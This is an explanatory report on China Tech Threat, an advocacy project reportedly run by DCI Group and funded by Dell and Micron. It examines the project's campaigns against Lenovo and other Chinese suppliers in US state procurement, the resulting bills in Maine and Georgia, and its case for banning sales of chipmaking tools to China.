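# China Tech Threat: its backers, its campaigns against Chinese technology companies, and their effect on US policy

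## Who runs China Tech Threat and who pays for it

China Tech Threat (CTT) is an American advocacy project that campaigns against Chinese technology companies. Since its website appeared in 2019, CTT has published reports, held events, filed comments with regulators and helped state legislators draft bills. Most of this work aims either to stop US governments from buying the products of companies with Chinese owners or to restrict what American firms may sell to Chinese chipmakers. Its main targets include the computer maker Lenovo and the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC).

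Bloomberg Businessweek reported in January 2024 that CTT, which looks to the public like a small research institute, is a project of DCI Group, a public affairs firm in Washington. It also reported that Dell and Micron have helped pay for CTT. Dell competes with Lenovo, and Micron competes with YMTC.

CTT's most prolific author is Roslyn Layton, an American telecoms economist who lives in Denmark. Her *Roslyn Layton, PhD Research on Chinese Government Technologies* lists six CTT reports from June 2020 to August 2023, on subjects ranging from banks' computer suppliers to chipmaking machines. Her list of events begins with an August 2019 teleconference with Mike Gallagher, then a Republican congressman. The newest CTT item is a comment to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, dated 17 January 2024, eight days before the Bloomberg article came out. No later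 report or event has been found, but this is weak evidence that the project has ended, since Layton's whole list stops in March 2024. It is unknown whether CTT is still active in late 2026.

Much of CTT's work is about export controls, rules that require a government licence to sell certain goods, software or know-how abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes these rules, grants the licences and keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which companies may sell controlled US goods only under licence. After BIS listed the telecoms company Huawei, it still approved many licences for sales to the company because the goods were low-end, as a guest explained in The China Project's *How did a Chinese chipmaking firm get through the U.S. export ban?* The controls also cover more than hardware. Kurland (2026), in *New Export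 Controls on Remote Access*, discusses a new Commerce Department rule that restricts China's remote use of advanced computing.

A listing can also protect an American company from a competitor. Layton (2020), in *The Art of Balancing Economic and National Security*, recalls that BIS said it listed the Chinese memory-chip maker Fujian Jinhua in 2018 partly because the company threatened the "long term economic viability" of American firms that supply the military. So it is fair to ask who pays the people who call for a listing, even when their security argument is good.

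### The people

Layton is senior vice president of Strand Consult, a Danish telecoms consultancy owned by her husband, John Strand. She holds a doctorate from Aalborg University and served on a presidential transition team for the FCC.

Accounts of the founding differ. Layton's 2020 paper lists her as "Co-Founder" without naming any other founder. Two later biography pages, the National Security Institute's *Roslyn Layton* and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Roslyn Layton* (2025), credit her alone with founding CTT, which both describe as a think tank. In 2024 the Washington news outlet NOTUS reported in *Are America's Tech Companies Fanning the Flames of Anti-China Sentiment?* that Layton and Strand founded the website together. Some of these differences are probably due to loosely written biographies. But none of the three versions gives DCI Group a role in the founding, while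 in Bloomberg's account the whole project belongs to DCI.

The most visible figure after Layton is James "Spider" Marks, a retired Army major general who was a senior intelligence officer in the 2003 Iraq war and later ran the Army's intelligence school. His title at CTT is "principal". In February 2023 he hosted the webinar that launched a CTT report on state purchasing and published a Newsweek essay comparing Lenovo computers in government offices to the Chinese surveillance balloon that had just crossed the country.

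No dated source found so far establishes what role Steve Yates had in CTT, or when. According to *Steve Yates*, a Federalist Society speaker biography, he worked in Vice President Dick Cheney's office from 2001 to 2005, then as president of Radio Free Asia, and then at the America First Policy Institute, where he launched a China programme. He has since joined the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, as its senior research fellow for China.

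It is not established that Layton or Yates has ever testified before Congress in CTT's name. Layton's own list has four filings under "Testimony", but these are written comments to the FCC, which anybody may submit. She filed all four for CTT, three of them with partners. Her biography at the Foundation for American Innovation mentions testimony to the US Senate on spectrum reform, among other subjects, but it is not established whom she represented there. The only legislative testimony clearly given in CTT's name is by Marks, who submitted it to the Maine legislature in March 2023 as "the principal of China Tech Threat". He supported a bill against state contracts with companies that the Chinese government owns or operates.

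### What would count as astroturfing

Astroturfing means presenting a sponsor's paid message as independent or grassroots opinion. Corporate funding alone doesn't make something astroturf. A think tank can take money from Dell and list Dell as a donor, and readers can then discount what it publishes about Lenovo. A trade association is even more open, because its declared purpose is to speak for its members.

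CTT worked with the Coalition for a Prosperous America, which describes itself as "exclusively representing domestic producers and workers", on a 2023 report about American makers of chipmaking equipment. The Coalition's press release, *New CPA/CTT Cash Over Country Report Exposes American Companies Profiting From Deals*, described whom the Coalition represents but contained nothing about who paid for CTT.

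CTT offers expert opinion, and the doubt is whether that opinion is independent. It has never posed as a citizens' movement, so the "grassroots" half of the definition fits it badly. The label would fit in full only if CTT had hidden both a sponsor and its real operator, and if the sponsor gained from the campaign and controlled what CTT published. The evidence for some of these conditions is much better than for others.

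### The sponsors

CTT keeps its funders secret. Layton told Bloomberg that it "does not disclose its partners" because the Chinese government targets people, companies and countries that disagree with it.

The evidence for who those partners are comes from unnamed sources. In Bloomberg's *Dell, Micron Backed a Group Raising Alarms on Rivals' China Ties* (Ford, 2024), people with knowledge of the matter, who asked for anonymity because they feared professional repercussions, said that Dell had been one of CTT's main financial backers and that Micron had also funded it. Dell did not answer Ford's questions and Micron declined to comment; neither company responded to NOTUS later that year. Lenovo, which has an obvious interest in the story and whose chief legal officer is quoted in it, hosts a licensed reprint on its news site, but Bloomberg did the reporting.

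How much Dell and Micron paid, and over what period, is unknown, and Ford could not establish whether other companies had helped to fund or operate CTT. "One of the main backers" could therefore describe a company that covered the costs of a cheap website or one that funded a national lobbying campaign.

Layton's reason for secrecy, fear of Chinese retaliation, deserves some weight. In 2023 China restricted sales of Micron's products, which put billions of dollars of annual revenue at risk. Dell had worried about retaliation long before that. Ford reports that after Lenovo bought IBM's laptop business in 2005, Dell reprimanded an employee for telling a prospective customer that buying Lenovo meant supporting the Chinese government. But the same fear is also why a company would want somebody else to make its argument, and it justifies only withholding names. CTT could still have told readers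 that competitors of the companies it criticised were paying for the work, although with so few American computer makers, readers could easily have guessed which ones.

Lisa Keim, the Republican state senator behind the Maine bill, told Ford that CTT had helped her with research and legal language, and that she hadn't known about Dell's money. It didn't bother her. "I'm doing it for the sake of Maine people," she said. In his testimony for her bill, Marks described CTT as an organisation that studies Chinese technology and offers policy solutions, but mentioned no funder. He attached CTT's *States of Denial vs. States of Momentum* (2023), the report from the February webinar, which warns lawmakers to "be vigilant against corporate lobbying" by Chinese companies and the American resellers of their equipment.

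### The operator

DCI Group has a long record of campaigns for corporate clients. Ford reports that it has helped Exxon Mobil fight climate regulation, Altria promote vaping as a healthier alternative to cigarettes, and the Malaysian palm oil industry answer allegations of human trafficking. Its clients have also included Dell and Micron. Ford's sources for the claim that CTT is a DCI project are people familiar with the matter and documents that Businessweek viewed.

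NOTUS then found evidence that does not depend on anonymous sources. Word processors and design programs store metadata in each file they create, often including the name of the person who worked on it. The metadata in documents posted on CTT's website over several years contained the names of at least five DCI employees. Someone later replaced some of the files with copies that had no metadata, but the Internet Archive had already saved the originals. DCI's managing partners did not respond to NOTUS.

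Five names across several years suggest regular involvement, but they don't show who commissioned a document or gave it final approval. Alone, they would also be consistent with Layton and Strand hiring DCI only to produce the documents. Bloomberg's sources and documents suggest DCI had a bigger role.

CTT released its first report on state contracts in February 2020, at a teleconference with Senator Marco Rubio. The Washington Times (2020) reported that Strand Consult had produced it, which may be true of the research, but did not mention the Washington firm.

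State lobbying records also show that DCI has represented Dell in many state capitals. CTT pressed for bans on buying Lenovo equipment at the state level too, but the records do not show that Dell's fees paid for CTT. YMTC has since alleged in court that Micron funded the site and that DCI secretly runs it, but its complaint is only one party's account and is not further evidence.

### Who gains

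CTT's targets closely match its reported sponsors' competitors. Ford ran a Google keyword search of CTT's website and found nearly 900 mentions of Lenovo, more than of Huawei and TikTok combined. But James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Ford that he considers Lenovo "sort of a lesser risk" and that Huawei and TikTok's owner worry him more.

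In her 2020 paper, Layton called on BIS to put the Chinese chipmakers SMIC, YMTC and ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) on the Entity List. YMTC and CXMT make memory chips, as Micron does. *States of Denial*, a CTT report about the laptops, printers, cameras and drones that state governments buy, also urges state leaders to press Washington to list CXMT, although states have no power over that decision. The request is odd in a report on state purchasing and easier to understand if Micron was helping to fund CTT, but someone who sincerely feared Chinese chipmaking might well have made it anyway.

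The same report also attacks Hikvision, which makes surveillance cameras, and DJI, which makes drones, though neither obviously competes with Dell or Micron. Either CTT's concerns go beyond its known sponsors' interests, or it has sponsors nobody has identified.

The two reported sponsors, Micron and Dell, also do not always have the same interests. Sobolik, writing for the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, notes reports that Dell and HP have turned to CXMT for cheaper memory during a shortage. Measures that weaken CXMT would still benefit Micron, but Dell could lose a supplier.

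### Who decides what CTT publishes

The case is weakest on whether Dell or Micron told CTT what to write. Neither Ford nor NOTUS produced a contract, an email or a draft showing that either company did. Marks told Ford that he stood by his arguments about Lenovo, and Layton said she had "never engaged with any expert who has doubted CTT's research".

Strand told NOTUS, "On the content on China Tech Threat, we have made money." He declined to say whether DCI had paid him or Layton, but said that Dell and Micron were not paying clients of his firm. He later wrote to say that by making money he had meant that the website demonstrated the couple's expertise in the semiconductor supply chain.

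These statements don't rule out that Dell paid DCI and DCI paid Strand Consult. Dell would not have been Strand Consult's client in that case, and he declined to answer the question about DCI. Nobody has shown that such payments took place.

Strand also said, "I've never been told what to write and how to write it," and denied that he or Layton had ever altered a position for a client. He may well be right, but a sponsor has no need to instruct writers who already agree with it. "There is no safe Chinese technology," Layton says on the Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy's page *Roslyn Layton, PhD*, and someone who believes that will criticise Lenovo without prompting. A sponsor's money can still affect which companies the reports cover, how often, and how many legislators hear about them. The 900 mentions of Lenovo would be consistent with that kind of influence, but also with Strand and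 Layton believing, as Layton argued in print in 2020, that Washington had been tough on Huawei and TikTok and had let Lenovo off.

Layton's standing as an independent commentator has also suffered because Forbes, where she was a regular contributor, retracted more than 300 of her articles. Forbes told NOTUS that it did so over "a failure to follow our editorial guidelines", but declined to say which guidelines. There is no public evidence that the reason was an undisclosed conflict of interest, and Layton's journalism has ranged well beyond China, to cryptocurrency and railway regulation. Strand said that Forbes never told the couple why it had removed the articles, and he denied that his wife had any conflict of interest.

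## The campaign against Lenovo, DJI and other Chinese suppliers to government

CTT argues that American governments should stop buying Lenovo's computers. It says that a Chinese state body owns part of the company, that Chinese law can compel a company to hand over data, and that a computer's maker can access what is stored on it. CTT has used much the same reasoning against DJI and the printer maker Lexmark.

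### Who owns Lenovo

CTT's *States of Denial* traces the Chinese state's stake in Lenovo through two companies. Legend Holdings owns 32.5% of Lenovo, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body that helped fund Lenovo's founding in 1984, owns 29% of Legend's shares through a holding company. Multiplying these stakes gives the Chinese state about 9.4% of Lenovo. The Washington Examiner's *CCP-linked firms ramp up lobbying activity, tap Trump-adjacent operatives* puts Legend's stake at 36%, which would raise the state's share to a little over 10%.

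CTT's conclusion that the Chinese government is Lenovo's largest shareholder is true only if all of Legend's stake counts as the government's. A minority holding can still bring influence, and Lenovo has conceded that Legend has "some influence" over it while denying that the government has control. CTT also calls Lenovo "Chinese government-owned", when it can fairly be called only "partly state-owned". The difference matters when a legislature has to define which companies to ban.

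### What Chinese law requires

CTT relies on Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which it paraphrases as requiring every business registered in China to hand over whatever the Ministry of State Security demands. The article's wording is broader and vaguer, obliging all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law. CTT also says the National Intelligence Law makes network operators store some data in China and submit to "spot-checks", but those duties come from the Cybersecurity Law.

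Lenovo told Ford that the data-sharing rules apply only to its operations within China. Marks told Maine's legislators that the rules also bind Chinese businesses operating abroad. CTT makes a stronger argument when it quotes Jerome Cohen, a law professor at New York University, who said that Huawei could not resist any order from the Chinese government or the Communist Party. Beijing can put pressure on a company headquartered in China whatever the wording of Article 7, and Lenovo's reply does not address that.

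### Whether a laptop gives its maker access

A company can be made to hand over only the data it has, and a computer maker does not normally hold its customers' files. To give Beijing a state agency's records, Lenovo would have to build a backdoor into the agency's computers or send them a malicious update. Both are technically possible, so the risk depends on how likely they are.

CTT's most striking evidence is the account of Lee Chieffalo, who managed a Marine Corps network in Iraq. According to Layton's *New York Spent $28 Million On Restricted Chinese Tech*, he testified in federal court in 2010 that Lenovo laptops sold to the military had contained a chip that recorded data and sent it to China. This would settle the matter if confirmed, but neither Layton nor CTT cites a technical examination of such a chip. CTT also points to Superfish, advertising software that Lenovo installed on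 laptops sold in 2014. It was a serious security failure, but an American company made it, and it is poor evidence of an order from Beijing.

Another of CTT's examples is an attack that its proposed ban on Lenovo would not have prevented. *States of Denial* describes how hackers working for China broke into six state governments' networks through a flaw in a web application for managing animal health. Nothing in CTT's account of the attack involves a Chinese supplier.

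Lenovo says that its supply chain is much the same as Dell's and HP's. If the danger lies in Chinese parts and factories, switching brands removes little of it. CTT would have to argue that Lenovo's owners could influence its designs and software updates in a way that Dell's could not. That argument is reasonable, but it depends almost entirely on the state's stake in Lenovo, which is about a tenth. James Lewis, who ranks Lenovo below Huawei and TikTok as a risk, told Ford that with Chinese technology "it's easy for any story to get legs".

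### Official concerns

US government concern about Lenovo predates CTT. In 2006, thirteen years before CTT's website appeared, the State Department said it would not use Lenovo equipment on classified servers. According to CTT, the Navy replaced $378 million worth of IBM servers in 2015 after Lenovo bought that business. In a July 2019 report on the department's purchases of off-the-shelf equipment, the Defense Department's inspector general named Lenovo's computers as a potential "cyberespionage risk". Lenovo says that it has refuted many of these assertions, or that they were resolved years ago.

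CTT has sometimes made the official position sound harsher than it is. Marks told Maine's legislators that the Defense Department had banned Lenovo and Lexmark technology, but the 2019 audit that CTT often cites was about the department's continuing purchases of it. Section 889 of a federal defence law bars agencies from buying certain equipment from five Chinese companies, including Huawei and Hikvision, but Lenovo is not among them. HP lobbied Congress to restrict federal purchases of Lenovo equipment and failed. In September 2026, Loynds (2026), in *Why Is Lenovo Not Banned In The USA*, reported that the federal government was still spending millions on the company's computers. Laura Quatela, Lenovo's chief legal officer, told Ford that the company had passed several federal security reviews and supplied 70 federal agencies.

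An office that handles classified material can reasonably refuse a small risk that a state lottery might accept, and federal agencies have roughly followed this principle. China Tech Threat wants states to go further than the federal government has.

### From spending totals to bills

CTT's first press event, a teleconference with Mike Gallagher on 21 August 2019, covered the inspector general's audit. Its second, with Marco Rubio on 24 February 2020, focused on the states. Rubio said that state governments were "largely" unaware of the threat, according to Nextgov's *Report Warns of Tech Threats From ‘Other’ Chinese Companies* (2020).

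The report released with Rubio set the pattern for CTT's later campaigns. CTT searches public contract and payment records for a brand, adds up the spending in each state, and publishes the total with the names of agencies that bought the equipment. It prefers to name courts, police forces and election offices. It then briefs legislators, offers them bill language and testifies for the bill. The method is cheap and gives every legislator a figure for their own state. The totals show how much equipment a state bought, but they are not evidence that any data leaked.

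The figures are imprecise. Nextgov reported that at least 43 states held contracts with the Chinese-owned companies in the 2020 report, while The Washington Times put it at more than 30. CTT later gave the figure as both "40" and "nearly 40". Its 2023 update found that 28 states had paid Lenovo and Lexmark more than $230 million since 2015. Georgia, Utah, Idaho and Florida accounted for about three-fifths of that. The state totals can't be compared directly because they cover different periods, such as three years for Georgia and eight for Idaho.

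The figures for New York are the most inconsistent. In an article first published in Forbes, Layton wrote that the state had spent nearly $15 million on Lenovo products and over $13 million on Lexmark products, a total of $28 million. CTT's 2023 table lists $2.4 million for New York from 2018 to 2022. The larger figure may cover more years, or include contracts and resellers that the table leaves out, but Layton doesn't give the period. The article's date is also doubtful, because her publication list puts it in October 2020, but it mentions money from the American Rescue Plan, which Congress passed in March 2021. Layton also cites CTT's analysis in the article without mentioning that she co-founded the group.

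CTT had help with bill language from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group in which conservative state legislators and companies draft model laws. In May 2022, Georgia passed a law against state contracts with companies "owned or operated by the Government of China". Two ALEC task forces adopted it as the basis for a model bill that July, and CTT promoted the model to other states. The model text in ALEC Exposed's *An Act to Prohibit State Contracts with Chinese Government-Owned or Affiliated Technology* also bars such companies from bidding through a third party. Ford reports that CTT has at times worked with ALEC, but it is not established that CTT wrote any of the model. Legislators could also draw on the Heritage Foundation's model bill, *An Act to Prohibit Procurement from Chinese State-Controlled Technology Manufacturers*, published in January 2024.

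A Virginia bill exempted companies from its restrictions if their acquisitions had satisfied the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, the federal panel that reviews foreign takeovers for security risks. CTT called this a "massive loophole" because the panel had let Lenovo buy its American businesses.

### The Maine bill

Lisa Keim's bill in Maine, LD 877, illustrates CTT's whole method. The documents support her account of CTT's help. *Testimony of Senator Lisa Keim* (2023), her written evidence to a legislative committee, puts Maine's spending on Lenovo at $5,350,803, the figure CTT had published a month earlier. It also repeats CTT's thirty-word sentence about "spot-checks" word for word, including the mistake about which law it comes from. Keim concluded that if any part of the state government used Chinese technology, the Communist Party "has access to our private information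 upon request".

In a newspaper essay, *We need to take a stand against China* (2023), Keim urged Maine to join "11 others" that were taking action. CTT's report had also counted eleven states with pending bills, but its count included Maine.

Marks also testified for the bill. When the hearing turned to how real the risk from Lenovo was, one legislator said, "I just Googled it, and it's, like, all over the place." Ford found that a search for "Lenovo China risks" returned several first-page results featuring CTT's research. The legislator may have mistaken the campaign's material for independent confirmation of its claims.

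The committee backed the bill by seven votes to two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Maine panel advances plan to ban Chinese contracts*. But the version that passed, set out in the Maine State Legislature's *Committee Amendment to S.P. 374, L.D. 877*, replaced the whole text and renamed the bill "An Act to Increase Cybersecurity in Maine". It requires the state's chief information officer to keep lists of prohibited companies and technologies, including everything that federal agencies have identified as a security risk. State agencies can ask for waivers. The bill became law without the governor's signature on 1 May 2024, according to the legislature's *History and Final Disposition LD 877 / SP0374*.

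The resulting list, in the Maine Office of Information Technology's *Prohibited Technologies* (2024), includes Huawei, Hikvision, DJI and TikTok, but not Lenovo or Lexmark. The law separately forbids contracts with any "foreign adversary business entity", which covers companies that a foreign adversary owns or controls "directly or indirectly". It is unclear whether an indirect stake of about a tenth makes Lenovo such an entity. Bidders certify only their own status, so an American reseller could apparently still sell Maine a Lenovo laptop, a gap CTT had warned states about.

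So CTT helped to start a bill that became law, and the law may not stop the purchases that Keim and Marks complained about.

### What the states have done since

By January 2024, CTT counted nearly 20 states that had introduced or passed bills or issued executive orders against Chinese technology in government purchasing. Its March 2020 report had found one state with such a restriction. The newer count gives a bill that died in committee the same weight as a law in force, and the laws themselves vary widely in effect.

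CTT praised Georgia's 2022 law for leaving "little room for ambiguity", and Keim cited the state as one that had removed Chinese systems from its contracts. Yet Lenovo still held statewide contracts three years later. A second law, *House Bill 113*, repealed the earlier provisions on China and required the Georgia Technology Authority to keep a list of prohibited suppliers. The state deemed Lenovo a prohibited supplier under this law, and from 1 July 2025 public bodies could no longer buy its products, even through resellers, as Georgia Tech told its staff.

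Lenovo sued that August. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Lenovo says new Georgia law unfairly bars it from doing business* (2025), Lenovo alleges in its complaint that the state dropped it without notice and without assessing whether any particular product was a risk. There is no known ruling. There is also no evidence that CTT was involved in the 2025 law, which took effect almost eighteen months after the project's last known filing.

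### Lenovo's sales and its lobbyists

Ford reports that Lenovo's share of the US government market has fallen steadily since CTT's website appeared in 2019. Woo Jin Ho, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, inferred from the sales data that the campaign had some tangible effect, though he acknowledged many other factors. Quatela gave more direct evidence, saying that Lenovo had lost some contracts because of CTT, but she did not say how many.

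The trend alone doesn't show how much CTT contributed, because other pressures were building in the same years. The Pentagon audit came out in the same summer as CTT's first press call, HP was giving lawmakers its own reports on Lenovo's ownership, and suspicion of Chinese technology was growing in both parties. A fairer test would compare states where CTT campaigned hard with similar states where it did not, but nobody has published one. CTT's own data are some evidence against a large early effect. Its 2023 report lists eight states, including Georgia and Florida, where spending on Lenovo and Lexmark appeared to have risen significantly in the past few years. But spending can rise while market share falls if a state buys more computers of every brand.

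Lenovo also lobbies, and in April 2025 it hired Ballard Partners, a firm with close ties to President Trump, to work on trade and technology issues. The contract appears in public lobbying records under Lenovo's name. Ballard told the Washington Examiner that it does not represent companies that the Chinese government owns or controls, and that Lenovo is not such a company.

### Drones and printers

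CTT acknowledges that DJI is not state-owned, but stresses that a Chinese state investment company has put money into it and that more than 900 American state and local bodies have used its drones. Layton lists two CTT filings from September and October 2021 in an FCC proceeding on security threats from communications equipment. The proceeding concerned equipment authorisation, the approval that wireless devices need before going on sale in the United States. CTT's two later filings were in a separate proceeding on open internet rules.

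The FCC has since gone much further, proposing in July 2026 to end imports and marketing of drones and cameras from nine companies, including models it had already authorised. Owners could keep flying the drones they have, according to sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026). *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved* (Popa, 2026) reports that the plans cover approved DJI models with laser scanners, thermal cameras or spraying systems, and that comments are open until 2 September. DJI is also fighting the Pentagon's decision to label it a Chinese military company. An appeals court has ordered a fresh review but left the label in place for now, Tom's Hardware reports in *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban*. Federal suspicion of DJI predates CTT. Immigration officials warned about its drones in 2017, and the Pentagon stopped buying off-the-shelf drones in 2018.

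A Chinese-led group of investors bought Lexmark, which began as part of IBM, in 2016. In 2023 CTT put the Chinese stake at 49%, but in 2025 the Washington Examiner described the Chinese company Ninestar as the majority owner. Here too, a government agency objected before CTT did. In 2018 the Social Security Administration persuaded a federal court that Lexmark's printers were an unacceptable supply-chain risk because of the company's Chinese ownership. Xerox, an American company, completed its purchase of Lexmark in July 2025, so CTT's ownership argument against buying new Lexmark printers no longer applies.

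## The case for tighter export controls on chipmaking tools and AI chips

CTT also wants to limit what American companies sell to China. It made this case most fully in *Cash Over Country*, an August 2023 report with the Coalition for a Prosperous America, written by Layton and the coalition's chief economist, Jeff Ferry. Ferry and Layton (2023) argue that China is building its legacy-chip industry with American machines and that depending on that industry would be dangerous. They conclude that the US government should stop all sales of chipmaking tools to Chinese chipmakers.

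### Legacy chips and toolmakers

The industry sorts chips by "node", a size in nanometres (nm) that roughly indicates how small their transistors are. Legacy chips come from older processes, usually 28 nm and larger, though Ferry and Layton note that some definitions go down to 14 nm. Almost every car and home appliance contains them, and so do most weapons. Ferry and Layton give the example of Israel's Iron Dome missile defence system, whose chips in 2012 would all count as legacy today.

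The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party defines legacy chips more narrowly. Its October 2025 report on sales to China, *Selling the Forges of the Future*, calls processor chips legacy only above 40 nm and "foundational" between 16 nm and 40 nm. A 28 nm chip is therefore legacy to CTT but foundational to the committee, which matters when comparing the bans they propose.

Five toolmakers sell an estimated 80–85% of the world's chipmaking machines. ASML, in the Netherlands, dominates lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Lam Research, in the United States, and Tokyo Electron, in Japan, make machines that deposit, etch and clean the layers of a chip. The other two are American companies. KLA makes inspection equipment, and Applied Materials makes most kinds of chipmaking machine except lithography machines. Chip factories, or fabs, also rely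 on the toolmakers to maintain the machines.

### Why CTT wants the sales to stop

CTT had already warned about legacy chips in its paper *Every Chip Matters* (April 2023). *Don't Ignore Chinese Legacy Chips as an Economic and Security Threat*, in The National Interest, presented the paper's argument to a wider audience, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Letting China Dominate Legacy Chip Production Would Be a Catastrophic Mistake* (2023) endorsed it. Layton advises the foundation, which later joined CTT in two FCC filings, so its endorsement adds little independent support.

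*Cash Over Country* warns that China could use chips in American weapons for sabotage or spying, and could withhold chips in a crisis, as it cut off critical minerals to Japan in 2010. The paper also warns that China's subsidised factories could flood the market and put American chipmakers out of business.

The sabotage argument has the least evidence behind it. Ferry and Layton quote a former national security adviser on what "a single compromised chip" could do, but they cite no case of one. There is better evidence for the danger of a cut-off. Ford Motor Company said it lost production of 1.3 million vehicles to the pandemic chip shortage, which illustrates how much damage a shortage can do, although nobody withheld those chips on purpose. Ferry and Layton also quote a Peking University professor who suggested that China could respond to American restrictions by blocking 80% of its legacy-chip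 exports. That possibility is a reason to avoid dependence, but also to be cautious about CTT's plan, which might provoke that response while American companies still needed the chips.

China's share of global legacy-chip production is growing quickly. Rhodium Group's *Thin Ice* puts it at 17% in 2015 and about 31% at the end of 2023, and cites a forecast that China will have 39% of capacity by 2027. That would be a large share, but short of the "looming Chinese monopoly" in the subtitle of *Every Chip Matters*.

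Ferry and Layton make four recommendations on export controls:

1. Stop American toolmakers from selling Chinese companies any technology for making legacy chips.
2. Deny the toolmakers' outstanding licence applications, and any others for shipping chipmaking equipment in 2023.
3. Adopt, together with Japan and the Netherlands, a "presumption of denial" for all controlled technology bound for China, so that officials refuse a licence unless there is a strong reason to grant it.
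4. Stop sales to Chinese companies of the software used to design legacy chips.

They also want Washington to spend more of its chip subsidies on making legacy chips at home. None of the four recommendations mentions servicing machines already in China, so fabs there could apparently keep running with American help.

### What the sales figures show

The report's main evidence is the toolmakers' sales in China. Between 2018 and 2022, the combined China sales of Applied Materials, KLA and Lam rose from $7.54 billion to $15.3 billion, or 103%. With ASML included, they rose from $9.7 billion to $18.4 billion, or 89%. The ASML row below is the total for all four companies minus the three American companies' sales.

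| Sales to China | 2018 ($bn) | 2022 ($bn) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLA | 0.64 | 2.66 | +314% |
| Lam Research | 1.78 | 5.41 | +203% |
| Applied Materials | 5.11 | 7.25 | +42% |
| Three American companies | 7.54 | 15.3 | +103% |
| ASML | 2.2 | 3.1 | +41% |
| All four | 9.7 | 18.4 | +89% |

Most of the increase came from a worldwide boom in chipmaking. The four companies' total sales grew by 64% over the same period. China accounted for 21.5% of those sales in 2018. Had its share stayed the same, it would have bought about $16.0 billion worth of equipment in 2022. Market growth therefore explains roughly $6.3 billion of the $8.7 billion rise, and China's larger share the other $2.4 billion. That share fell from 26.6% to 24.7% in the final year.

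Ferry and Layton contrast China's growing share with a fall in the American share from 11.4% to 9.8%. But the three American companies' sales at home rose by 82%, and the American share fell partly because ASML's US sales, again calculated by subtraction, dropped by about a tenth. The fall is therefore weak evidence for the report's claim that American companies put cash over country.

The figures also appear to include sales to foreign-owned fabs in China, because the table in the report sorts revenue by region. Ferry and Layton themselves write that Western companies own the fabs that produce many of China's chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that Chinese state-owned companies provided 42% of the five toolmakers' China revenue in 2022 (*New Investigation Reveals U.S. and Allied Companies Boosted the CCP's Semiconductor Industry*, 2025). The rest must have come from private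 Chinese companies and foreign-owned fabs, in unknown proportions.

Later figures support CTT's case much better. The five toolmakers' sales to China reached $38 billion in 2024, up 66% in two years, and made up 39% of their worldwide revenue. State-owned companies' share of those sales rose to 69%. Some of the buying was probably stockpiling before new controls, but CTT was right that sales would keep growing.

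### The complaints about BIS

Ferry and Layton accuse BIS of approving nearly everything exporters ask for. Their main example is SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. They write that between 9 November 2020 and 20 April 2021, the Commerce Department "either approved or returned without action" 99.5% of applications to export technology to SMIC.

The figure combines approvals with applications returned without action, so it shows that BIS denied almost nothing, but not how much it approved. An approval lets the sale go ahead. BIS returns an application without making a decision if, for example, the sale needs no licence or the application is incomplete, in which case the exporter still can't ship. The figure also doesn't measure the value of the goods, and it covers a period that began before BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020. Still, the House Select Committee on the CCP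 later found that BIS had listed SMIC with a "permissive" licensing policy and had kept granting licences for chipmaking equipment, which supports the broader complaint.

CTT's criticism of inspections is stronger. The US government had only two officers to check how buyers throughout China used controlled American technology. Steve Coonen, a former Pentagon adviser on Chinese technology, wrote on CTT's website that these checks were "practically useless" because the officers could not verify where the technology ended up. His article is not independent confirmation, but two officers plainly could not inspect many factories in a country that size.

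Another complaint concerns guidance that BIS issued three weeks after its October 2022 controls on advanced chipmaking. Some Chinese sites made both advanced chips, which the new rules covered, and legacy chips, which they did not. BIS told exporters they could supply the legacy part of such a site if they used "sufficient due diligence" to make sure their equipment stayed there. Lam's chief executive then told investors the company could ship some products it had previously excluded. Ferry and Layton reasonably ask whether the toolmakers were relying on their customers' promises, but they give no example of a customer moving a machine from legacy to advanced production.

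They also point out that Richard Ashooh, an assistant secretary of commerce responsible for export administration, left in 2020 to run government affairs at Lam. Such moves give officials a reason to stay on good terms with industry, but Ashooh's doesn't show that any licence was improper. CTT has also drawn on former Commerce officials, including Nazak Nikakhtar, another former assistant secretary, who helped write its report on defence supply chains.

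It is not known whether BIS or the toolmakers ever replied directly to *Cash Over Country*. Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, had told Congress in February 2023 that legacy chips were "ubiquitous". Ferry and Layton took this as reluctance to act, though it could also have been a practical objection to controlling something so common. KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, said he expected controls to remain on leading-edge technology. Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, complained that many of the more than 1,000 companies on the Entity List had nothing to do with national security. *Cash Over Country* calls his claim "patently inaccurate" but offers no evidence about the list as a whole.

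BIS began to address legacy chips in January 2024, when it started surveying American companies about their use of Chinese ones. Its *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors* found that users had limited information about their supply. The survey covered chip purchases, however, and did not restrict the sale of chipmaking tools.

In February 2026 BIS fined Applied Materials about $252 million, the legal maximum, for sending machines worth $126 million to a Chinese company on the Entity List without a licence. According to BIS's *News and Updates*, Applied shipped them through its Korean subsidiary in 2021 and 2022. One of the companies CTT criticised had therefore broken the rules, and the penalty came more than three years after the last shipment.

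### What a ban would cost

Ferry and Layton tell lawmakers not to worry that a presumption of denial would damage the economy. Controlled technology shipped to China in 2021 was worth only $1.5 billion, they write, or 1% of US exports to the country. That may be a fair estimate of the cost of a stricter policy on goods that already need a licence. But it understates the cost of their whole plan, because it excludes most of the tool sales they want to end, which needed no licence.

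The three American toolmakers' sales to China in 2022 were $15.3 billion, about ten times CTT's number. That total overstates what they would lose from a ban because it includes sales to foreign-owned fabs, but even half of it would be about five times CTT's number. By 2024, China provided 42% of Lam's revenue, 41% of KLA's and 36% of Applied's.

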